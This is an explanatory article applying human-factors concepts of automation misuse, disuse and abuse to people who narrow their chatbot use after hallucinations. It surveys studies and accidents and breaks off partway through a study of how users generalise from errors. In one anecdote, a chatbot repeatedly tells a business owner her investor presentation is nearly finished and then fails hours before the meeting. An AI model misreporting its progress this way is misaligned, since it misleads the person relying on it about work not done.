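# Use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation: users who cut back on chatbots after hallucinations

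## What do use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation mean?

Use, misuse, disuse and abuse are terms from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. They name four ways people deal with automation, which is a machine's performance of a task that a person used to do. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out the terms in *Humans and Automation* (1997), an article about systems such as autopilots, alarms and automatic trains. The terms may also fit a newer situation, in which a person finds out that an AI chatbot has stated something false and has to decide what to ask it from then on.

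Ines, an invented user, is a piano tuner who asks a chatbot about most things. One evening it tells her that a German maker built its last grand piano in 1931, but she has one of its grands from 1958 in her workshop. The answer is well written and includes a short account of the factory's closure, and she would have believed it if she hadn't known better. She keeps asking the chatbot about pianos and cooking, which she also knows well, but stops asking about her lease and her mother's tablets. For those she searches the web, rings the pharmacist, or lets the question drop. This is restricted use, which means using a chatbot for subjects where one can check its answers and avoiding it elsewhere. Whatever she does instead of asking, including nothing, is her fallback.

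The false answer was a hallucination, a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its source does not support. Shao (2025) describes a real case in *New sources of inaccuracy?*. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely word from statistical patterns in its training text. Grammar, tone and the usual shape of an answer appear throughout that text, so the model gets them right on nearly any subject. The year a particular factory closed may appear once or never, and the model then produces a plausible year just as fluently. Letting the model search the web first helps, but it may find a bad source, as with the bees. Shao argues that hallucinations will persist for as long as models work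 by predicting words, though they could still be very rare. In one test that Shao cites, on scientific topics with a broad consensus, only 0.6% of the references ChatGPT gave were hallucinated.

### The four terms

Parasuraman and Riley reviewed theoretical, experimental and analytical work from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine. A National Academies report from the same year listed medicine, ground transport, process control and shipping as fields where automation had affected people's performance much as it had in cockpits. Chatbots are used in very different settings, but they fall within the usual definitions of automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, defines automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. It includes information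 retrieval among the fields that automation had already reached.

Use, the neutral term, means a person's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. With a chatbot, it means choosing whether to consult it. Ines made that choice when she asked about the piano maker, and again when she decided not to ask about the lease.

Misuse means relying on automation more than its performance warrants. One example in the 1997 article is poor monitoring by people busy with other tasks. In a flight simulator, they missed engine faults that an automated monitor had failed to report, although they caught most such faults when they did the monitoring themselves. Misuse of an aid that proposes answers is more like misuse of a chatbot. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the crew of an American Airlines jet descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995.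 The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon and chose the first match on the flight computer's list, which was a beacon behind them at Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon afterwards hit a mountain.

In AI policy, "misuse" usually means deliberate harm, such as using a model to write malware. The older sense doesn't imply malice, and it applies to how the Cali crew used their computer while trying to land.

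Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause it, because people ignore or disable a warning that has gone off for nothing too many times. They describe several disasters that resulted from ignored warnings. The term has kept this meaning, and *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, applies it to controllers who disregard alerts after frequent false ones.

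Disuse is rarely the only factor in an accident. Before the 1987 train collision at Chase, Maryland, someone had muted the cab whistle meant to alert a Conrail locomotive's crew to signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed the muting as a contributing factor. It attributed the collision itself to the engineer's impairment by marijuana and the absence of automatic backup devices, so it is hard to say how much difference a working whistle would have made.

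Designers or managers abuse automation when they automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people who work with the system. The operator's job then becomes a by-product, made up of whatever tasks are not automated. The 1997 article's example is a transit railway whose policy denied drivers manual control in bad weather.

The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) describes a fatal accident on the Washington Metro. On November 17, 1995, the superintendent of the Metro's control centre issued a notice that controllers could no longer let drivers leave automatic mode except in an emergency, because flat spots on the trains' wheels had increased. On the evening of January 6, 1996, snow fell and trains began to slide past platforms. One of the controllers told investigators that he had asked several times for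 permission to let drivers switch to manual, and that his superior had refused each time. The superior did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them. Train T-111 overran one station by all four of its cars and the next by one car. Because its front car was outside the station's track circuit, the train lost the setting that should have held it to 59 mph and defaulted to the maximum for that stretch of line, 75 mph. At Shady Grove, the end of the line, it ran about 470 feet past the platform and struck a parked train, killing the driver of T-111.

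The NTSB blamed the transit authority's management and board for making automatic running the standard in all weathers without understanding how the control system and the trains' brakes worked together, for not letting control-centre staff use their own judgement, and for failing to enforce a ban on parking spare trains in the path of arriving ones. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) to the authority, the agency added that the November notice had bypassed the procedure for changing an operating rule, so people from different parts of the operation had not scrutinised the policy. The policy also deprived drivers of regular practice in manual driving, which they would need whenever the automatic system failed.

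Misuse and disuse are errors by users, while designers and managers are responsible for abuse. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and the last minutes of T-111 suggest how. The radio controller knew that the train had reached 75 mph. When he asked whether it was slowing down, the driver read "35/35" from the display, and the controller concluded that the system was working. The train was still travelling at more than 50 mph. Taken alone, this exchange shows an operator relying too much on automation. But the controller also told the NTSB that he did not feel he had an emergency in which he could "put my job on the line" and order manual driving. Even if he had judged the system more accurately, he would still have needed permission to act.

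### How to tell misuse from disuse

Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would do better, and disuse as failing to rely on it when doing so would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss. Acting on a wrong answer is not in itself misuse, since every source is sometimes wrong. If a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it, the rule is to follow whichever source is right more often. Suppose a chatbot gets eight in ten lease questions right. Ines should rely on it if she would otherwise guess and be right half the time, but not if a tenancy lawyer would answer her questions for free.

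*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists ways people can go wrong in this comparison, including failing to notice that there are two options and misjudging how useful each would be.

Dzindolet and colleagues also turned the two terms into quantities. In one experiment participants looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a soldier was in the picture. About half the slides contained one, in varying degrees of camouflage. Before answering, the participants saw the verdict of an automated detector that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The experimenters measured misuse as the probability that a person erred when the detector had erred, and disuse as the probability that a person erred when the detector had been right:

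- misuse = P(person errs | aid errs) = 0.27
- disuse = P(person errs | aid is right) = 0.13

Misuse was thus about twice as likely as disuse, and it was the more likely error at all three levels of reliability. The measures are rough, because a participant who would have missed the soldier without help counts as misusing the detector if it missed him too. Still, the gap between the two figures is hard to explain unless the detector's verdicts influenced participants.

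In related experiments, participants saw the detector's verdict only after they had committed to an answer. At the end, they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count on ten randomly drawn slides, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision. Even among those who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. The task and the aid were much the same as before, but the change in procedure was enough to reverse the error, and people leaned towards disuse. This is a reason to apply the terms to particular decisions and to be cautious about sorting people into misusers and disusers.

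### Why use is hard to predict

According to Parasuraman and Riley, trust, mental workload, risk and self-confidence all affect whether a person uses automation. Each factor's effect is easy to predict on its own. For example, people tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than their own skill, or when they have too much to do. But the factors interact, and the studies in the review did not always find the expected effects. Operators gave high workload as a reason for switching automation on, yet experimenters who made tasks harder often saw no change in use. Deciding whether to use an aid also takes effort, which can put people off an aid that would have helped them. Two studies found no relation between people's attitudes to automation and how much they relied on it.

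Individuals also differ a great deal, as John Lee and Neville Moray found in experiments from the early 1990s that Dzindolet and colleagues summarise. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time. Some participants tended to use manual control and others automation, and they rarely switched within a session, even after a failure. Unlike these participants, Ines changed her chatbot habits after a single false date.

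Dzindolet and colleagues treat this result as evidence against a prediction by Bonnie Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. The inference is weak because a participant could have lost trust in a pump and still left its setting alone.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance for this reason. They define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. To connect the two, they use a model by the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their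 intentions. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

Ines may also distrust the chatbot on leases but copy its answer anyway because a form is due in the morning. Distrust doesn't explain all disuse, either. In one of the experiments with the soldier slides, only 23% of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Researchers therefore can't infer what people do with a chatbot's answers from a survey of how far they trust it, or what people believe from a log of their questions.

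Trust can fail to match a system's real capability even when it has a sound basis in experience. Lee and See describe this match by three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity. To illustrate the differences, suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time about cooking, 85% about leases and 60% about local bus times, and that Ines could state her trust as the percentage of right answers she expects.

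Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If she expects the chatbot to be right about bus times 95% of the time, she overtrusts it, which tends to lead to misuse, and she may miss her bus. If she expects it to be right about leases only 40% of the time, she trusts it too little and will probably not use it when it could have helped. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

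Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. Suppose Ines's expectations of the chatbot's accuracy range only from 78% for bus times to 82% for cooking. Her order and average are right, but the chatbot's actual accuracy varies by 35 percentage points and her expectations vary by only four. She will therefore treat a subject on which the chatbot is nearly always correct much like one on which it is wrong two times in five. Her resolution would also be poor if a new version of the chatbot made half as many errors and her trust barely changed.

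Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust applies to a particular part or function of the system rather than the whole. Someone with low specificity has one opinion of "the chatbot", while someone with high specificity might trust it to summarise a letter she has pasted in but not to recall a date, or trust it on cooking but not on buses. High specificity does not guarantee good calibration, because a person's separate opinions can all be wrong.

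Since the false date, Ines has judged the chatbot subject by subject instead of as a whole. But she bases her trust on how much she knows about each subject, whereas calibrated trust depends on how accurate the chatbot is, which need not match her knowledge. Shao notes that hallucination is rarer where knowledge is well established, so the chatbot may well be more accurate on the ordinary law of leases, which she has stopped asking about, than on the history of a small piano factory, where she can spot its mistakes.

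## What do people do after a chatbot gives them a false answer?

Ines stopped asking about leases and tablets after one false date. Surveys suggest that most people who notice a chatbot's mistakes react less sharply. They go on using it, often with more caution, and many say that they trust it as much as before. Nearly all of this evidence is what people report about themselves, though, and researchers often put quite different reactions under one name. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026), a study of university students, counts stopping, suspending, reducing and abandoning a technology all as "discontinuance", and counts the mere intention to do so as well. At least five responses are worth separating:

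- quitting chatbots altogether
- using the chatbot less for everything
- restricting it to certain subjects or tasks
- checking its answers more
- changing nothing

People can combine these. Ines restricts the chatbot, and she might also start looking up what it tells her about pianos. Restricting usually means asking fewer questions too, so in a survey that offers only "the same", "less" and "not at all", Ines would answer "less". She restricts her use to what she can check, but other people go by how serious a mistake would be for them.

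### Trust and use after hallucinations

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about their experience with ChatGPT. The online survey ran from December 6, 2024 to January 8, 2025 and had eleven open-ended and four multiple-choice questions, all optional. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. About two thirds lived in Germany and most of the others in Switzerland. The results exclude five people who had never used a language model. Of the remaining 187, 68% had encountered hallucinations, 18% had not, and 14% were unsure.

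In the survey, 49% of participants reported unchanged trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. The 49% may include many who had never noticed a hallucination. Among participants who had definitely met one, the share with unchanged trust could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on how many of the other participants reported unchanged trust. The reported losses are also uncertain, because the survey displayed an example of a hallucination and some participants lost trust only when they saw it. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Another wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT.

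Few participants described a change in how much they used chatbots. Ryser and colleagues mention two who cut back, one of whom now used ChatGPT "only as a supporting tool". Some others went back to googling for information, and a small group avoided language models altogether or in some domains. Their motives included personal values and a wish to think independently, so not all of this avoidance was a response to errors. One participant kept ChatGPT out of their studies because "I want to do my work myself". The count of two may be too low. The questions the paper describes are about hallucinations, trust and the role people give the model, so participants who had cut back may have had to bring it up themselves.

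One participant, who used language models in all areas of life, said they would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, "especially in areas where I have no knowledge myself", but relied heavily on its answers for everyday questions and purchases. This rule resembles Ines's, except that it also depends on the stakes. Ines's rule would stop her from asking which dishwasher to buy if she knew nothing about dishwashers, whereas this participant would ask and probably believe the answer, since a poor dishwasher is a bearable mistake. They were more likely to verify an answer if an error would have a large impact, if they knew little about the subject, or if the answer seemed illogical.

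Ryser and colleagues interpret such responses as evidence of calibrated trust. The responses show that people vary their trust, but calibration also requires trust to match the chatbot's reliability, and the survey didn't measure how often ChatGPT was right. Another participant put their trust at 100% when a mistake would be acceptable and at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes raise the accuracy a person needs before acting, but they don't make the answer itself less accurate. This participant may have been sensible about when to rely on ChatGPT without having a good idea of how reliable it was.

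Respondents also answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone's caution lasted. At the time, ChatGPT ran on models that are now several generations old.

### Less use or narrower use

In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. "Banal deception" is Simone Natale's term for people coming to false beliefs through a technology that does not intend to deceive them. After such an experience, 54.1% of those surveyed continued to use ChatGPT, 38.6% chose to use it less and 7.3% decided to stop.

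Reduced use is far more common here than in the German-language survey, perhaps partly because Zhan and colleagues asked everyone about it. They also included only people who had already encountered deceptive answers, whereas about a third of the German-speaking users had not or were unsure. "Deceptive" was a broad label, and the most common kinds were oversimplified answers (encountered by 54%) and outdated ones (42%), which aren't necessarily hallucinations. The figure for quitting is probably too low, because participants had to have used ChatGPT in the past six months, which excluded anyone who had given up on it earlier.

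The interviews suggest what people meant by "less". Eight of the 12 had cut their use of ChatGPT for the task in which it had misled them, and one had gone back to Google "after an initial enthusiasm". Two distinguished serious tasks from entertainment. If these people are typical, much of the 38.6% reflects people cutting back on particular tasks, although 12 interviews are too few to settle that. Three other interviewees carried on as before, explaining that they gave ChatGPT very simple tasks in which they could easily spot a false answer. Their reaction counts as no change, but they were already doing much of what Ines started doing after a chatbot gave her a false date.

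In the survey, people who said they verified every answer were more inclined to reduce their use than people who verified sometimes. This may be because people who check everything find more mistakes. Checking also takes some of the time the chatbot saves, which would make it less attractive even if it were usually right. Experiments also link errors to lower use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people would pay less to use an AI tool after it had made more errors.

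Students give some of the clearest accounts of restriction. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 college students submitted ChatGPT conversations over two weeks and noted what they had wanted and whether they had got it. One student became frustrated and "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". This student restricted use according to the chatbot's ability, whereas Ines does so according to her own. The student's frustration may have had little to do with false answers. Students reported failures in 45 of the 194 conversations analysed, and only seven of those failures were mainly factual errors or hallucinations. They rated their satisfaction with these seven at an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for conversations in which ChatGPT had misunderstood the request. Ojewale and colleagues suspect that the students had noticed only some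 of the false statements. The numbers are small, and the students chose which conversations to submit.

People can also limit their use of a chatbot without having caught it in an error. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) describes a postgraduate in biomedical AI who trusted ChatGPT to correct grammar but was less confident about tasks that involved references. He attributed his caution to his technical understanding of such models. Several user experience designers interviewed for *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) said that doubts about AI's answers kept them from using it more. Two had little trust in AI at first, partly because of news reports about hallucinations.

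People also limit their use of chatbots for reasons other than the risk of error. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that graduate students in computer science were open to more automation than they used in most of their academic tasks. The paper attributes this partly to whether they could detect errors, but also to accountability and to what they would learn by doing the work. A student who doesn't use a chatbot for an essay may be avoiding false references, or may want to learn to write essays.

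### Checking more

A count of questions won't show a change in someone who keeps asking a chatbot about everything but starts checking its answers. Many users say they check, but the share who say they always do varies widely between surveys. In the German-language survey, 38% said they always verify answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Among the users surveyed by Zhan and colleagues, fewer than 9% said they always did.

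In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) asked 1,000 Americans who used an AI system at least monthly how often they took each of seven steps to verify answers. The steps included looking for more information online, reading the chatbot's sources and talking to an expert. Only 14 people always verified and 39 never did. People may find it easier to say they "always verify" than to say they always take any particular step.

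Such reports may be unreliable for other reasons too. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who claimed to verify everything also accepted the model's summaries without question. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of a tool that alerts people to risks during chatbot conversations, answers depended on when and how the researchers asked. Participants reported checking no more often while the tool was running, and if anything slightly less. When asked later about conversations without the tool, 26 of 45 said they verified more than before the study.

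The survey results are more consistent on what prompts people to check an answer. A quarter of the German-speaking users said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error, and 39% of the Americans in the Warren and colleagues survey gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking. Nine of the 12 interviewees in the banal-deception study also based that decision on the task's importance. One of them had started checking only after first noticing a false answer, a sequence that a one-time survey can't show.

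Checking is harder when the user knows little about the subject. A solicitor, the only interviewee who checked almost every answer in detail, said he felt "incompetent" when an answer was about something unfamiliar and would take it as the truth. People who check often may still miss errors.

People who trust chatbots less may not check their answers more. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About two thirds agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean a perfect linear decrease in checking as trust rises. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so a weak relationship is still possible. The survey also used only one question for each attitude or habit, which is a crude measure.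 But the result fits the distinction between trust and behaviour, since a person can trust a chatbot and still check its answers out of habit.

### Changing nothing

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to study 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Nearly all were recruited as daily chatbot users. They recorded video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Many felt that AI had made them more capable, and even serious errors did not significantly change these people's use of it.

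Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of her life. Sal, a medical student, asked for investment advice and realised only well into the conversation that the chatbot had invented a key figure. He told the researchers that "it isn't supposed to be reliable" and that it couldn't break his trust because he had never trusted it.

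Beacock and colleagues argue from such cases that the usual trust frameworks may no longer explain how people use chatbots. The cases are evidence against the idea that people keep using a machine only if they find it reliable. But Lee and See had already separated trust from reliance, and Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse by comparing an aid with the alternative. By that standard, Rhonda may be right to keep using a chatbot that occasionally fails her if she would do worse without it. Sal's case is more worrying because his low trust in general didn't stop him from accepting a false figure for some time.

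The sample also makes persistence look more common than it is, because the researchers looked for people who had made AI a large part of their lives and so would not have met anyone who had given up after a false answer. Some participants limited what they used AI for, but for reasons unrelated to errors. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a wide circle of friends, used it mainly for work and information and saw no need to discuss sensitive personal matters with it.

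### Quitting

False answers rarely seem to make people stop using chatbots. When Warren and colleagues asked eight people in interviews to imagine a chatbot that was highly confident and wrong, a 17-year-old replied, "I would probably not use AI again." But in the same researchers' survey, 81% of respondents had received false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, although a third of them said this had happened only rarely. All the respondents were still monthly users, but this was a condition of taking part.

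A survey of the whole population avoids that problem. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026 by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, so the 33% includes anyone who had tried one and given up. In 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one, which should leave such people out. Current use therefore probably grew by more than 16 percentage points.

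This growth is hard to reconcile with a mass withdrawal, but it doesn't show that few people quit, because newcomers may outnumber them. Pew also asked the 51% who don't use chatbots for their reasons, and people could give more than one:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
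| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

About 23% of all US adults give inaccuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots. The published questions do not cover whether non-users had ever tried one, so we cannot tell how many of these people had received a false answer. Someone who gave up after a hallucination could give the same answers as someone who has only read about hallucinations and may know little about how well current chatbots perform.

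The Pew figures also don't establish whether people restrict their use of chatbots after false answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 86% of chatbot users search for information with them, but only 42% use them for medical advice and 27% for news. Someone who has never asked a chatbot about medicine may be avoiding errors, prefer a doctor, or be in good health.

Data that follow the same people over time could fill these gaps, but recent work only comes close. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) draws on households' browsing records, but its measure of adoption counts a household as a user once anyone there has used ChatGPT, so it can't detect quitting. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and found that most groups of new users soon drift away from a given model, though they may have moved to a better one.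 *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed the same people twice, and 108 of 439 participants (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. However, the study concerned companionship and well-being, and people leave a companion for many reasons besides factual errors.

*RAW* (2026) comes closest in method, describing a way to estimate from conversation logs how many users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. The method compares nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The paper also cites a 2020 finding by Li and colleagues that about 45% of long-term abandonments of a chatbot came after a single failure to make progress.

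None of these works connects a false answer to a user's later decision to quit or to ask about fewer subjects. That link is harder to establish than the effect of a refusal, because a refusal is hard to miss, while a log doesn't show whether the user noticed that an answer was false. One student in the pilot by Ojewale and colleagues sent ChatGPT 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript looked like a failure, but the student wrote in a note that about a tenth of what ChatGPT had written was inaccurate.

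## How far does one seen error lower reliance, and on which subjects?

Experiments can show how a false answer affects what a person does next, because researchers control when a system errs and who sees the error. In these experiments, several errors clearly lower reliance, while a single error has a small effect that is hard to measure. People also lose some trust in the system on other kinds of question, as Ines did when a false date about a piano maker put her off asking about her lease.

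### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, well before today's chatbots, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", a tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* summarises the pattern: people stop using simple tools after even minor mistakes and penalise them more harshly than they would a human adviser. Other researchers have found "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. How people react depends partly on whether the task seems objective and whether they can overrule the algorithm.

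Using a tool less after it makes a mistake, or giving it up, may be right if the tool is less accurate than its user had thought. Experimenters can judge whether the user overreacted only if they know how accurate the tool is. When they build the tool themselves, they can set its accuracy in advance.

### Confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied user trust with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 questions in a row, each with the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won or lost. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could know the answers or look them up, as some participants had done when the researchers tried real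 trivia questions.

The system was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so participants could learn to use its confidence to judge its answers. A control group saw only questions like these. Another group saw ten of them, then five that the system answered wrongly with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones.

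Participants who had seen the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They judged the system correctly less often (78% of the time, compared with 89%) and earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. A third group saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question.

These bets measure reliance indirectly. A participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that, so a low bet shows doubt about how to read the system rather than a refusal to accept its answers. Participants in every group had also seen wrong answers from the start, at a rate of about three in ten, but for the second group a high percentage no longer meant a right answer. Ines had a similar experience when she read a false date in a well-written paragraph, though her chatbot had never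 given her a percentage.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Change in bet (cents) | Average bet up to / after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to / after question 40 | Earnings per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 / 6.8 | 92% / 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 / 6.4 | 87% / 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 84% / 82% | 5.0 |
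| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 86% / 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 80% / 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 / 5.8 | 72% / 84% | 2.9 |

The drop after a single error was not statistically significant (p = 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about a quarter of the time). The experiment therefore can't establish whether one confident error has any effect. If the estimate of half a cent is right, the drop after one error was about a third of the drop after five. Beyond five errors, bets fell no further, but earnings continued to fall.

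Participants' judgement recovered more than their bets did. After question 40, the group that had seen five confident errors was right 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the control group, but still bet 1.5 cents less. Each cent they bet earned them 0.8 cents on average, so their caution reduced their earnings. The control group was also too cautious, since at 92% accuracy they would have earned most by betting the full 10 cents.

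Dhuliawala and colleagues describe trust as recovering very slowly, but they measured the recovery in questions, and the whole experiment took participants an average of 6.7 minutes. They note that people often use a search engine in bursts, and that the time in between might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Ines may feel differently about her chatbot after a week, but we can't predict that from a session of a few minutes.

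### What people will pay after seeing errors

The 2026 experiment on task difficulty used a generative tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from prompts attributed to another person. It failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group. Participants then saw a summary of its error rate and bid for chances to use it themselves. Each chance paid $0.50 if the tool produced the required diagram.

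For each bid, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, while everyone else kept their money. Economists use this procedure because a bid affects only whether a person buys, not the price, so people do best by bidding exactly what the purchase is worth to them.

If the tool succeeded as often as it had in the ten examples, a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, would value a chance at its success rate times $0.50:

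| Errors in ten examples | Mean bid | Risk-neutral value | Bid as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 84% |

All three groups bid less than the risk-neutral value, but this may not be disuse, because success also depended on the participant's own prompt. If participants expected to write a good enough prompt 60% of the time, the risk-neutral values would be $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15, so the first group would have bid the right amount and the third too much. Risk aversion and the effort of writing a prompt could also have lowered bids.

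The weak response to further errors is harder to explain this way. Between the group that saw one error and the group that saw five, the mean bid fell by 22%, while the risk-neutral value fell by 44%. If participants expected to write a poor prompt some of the time, all three risk-neutral values would be lower by the same proportion, and the fall would still be 44%. In Lee and See's terms, participants' resolution was poor, because their trust varied much less than the tool's reliability. But ten examples are a small sample, and people who already had an opinion of AI tools were right not to rely entirely on an observed error rate of 10% or 50%.

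The result doesn't fit well with the idea that people abandon a tool after a minor mistake. But every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first one mattered. Perhaps the first error had already lowered their bids, and later errors lowered them only a little more.

A study of shopping assistants compared an error with no error, but it measured intentions instead of payments. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study, published in August 2026. Sayyed Khawar Abbas and colleagues asked 590 consumers from 15 European countries to read a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with hallucinated details. Participants then rated how far the assistant had fallen short of their expectations. The average score was 4.48 after a hallucination and 2.18 after accurate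 advice.

In the researchers' statistical model, a disappointed shopper becomes more sceptical, thinks the assistant less competent and adjusts their trust in it. Participants who adjusted their trust more had weaker intentions to keep using the assistant or buy the product. Once the researchers accounted for this, the hallucination had no significant direct effect on intentions. That would fit Sal, the medical student who had never trusted his chatbot and so kept using it after it invented a figure. But participants answered about an imagined purchase, and the researchers assumed the order of the steps from disappointment to intention.

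The researchers also interviewed 25 consumers who had received wrong AI advice while shopping. According to Nordqvist, the consumers generally thought apologies and broad explanations less useful than changes that would prevent another false answer. This may help explain why later right answers in the betting game restored trust so slowly, since the participants had no reason to think anyone had fixed the fault.

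### How errors spread to other questions

An error could make a person doubt the chatbot on that one question, on the whole subject, or on everything. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make such inferences the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

This is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after the person has seen its answer to a different question, x′. A belief of 0 means that the person is sure it will fail, and 1 that they are sure it will succeed. If b(x | f) is the belief beforehand, the change is

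Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose Ines thought the chatbot had a 0.85 chance of answering a question about her lease correctly, and seeing it give a false date in piano history lowered this to 0.60, a change of −0.25. If she had thought that piano history had nothing to do with leases, the change would have been zero.

Such inferences affect how well a model performs in practice, because people choose which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues define performance in use as

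Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of a person's questions that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They then imagine two models. One can do arithmetic and nothing else. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. The second model is at least as good at everything. But suppose a user realises that the first can only do arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do all of mathematics. The user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. If the user divides their questions to the second model equally among the three subjects, it gets only two thirds of them right.

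The same mistake can also lead people to use a model too little. Someone who saw the second model fail at single-variable calculus might also stop using it for multivariable calculus, which it always gets right. They would avoid many wrong answers but lose an equal number of right ones.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to another question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in law, mathematics, literature and many other fields. When the researchers paired questions at random, most participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to look for pairs that would change people's minds. They eventually collected 18,972 examples.

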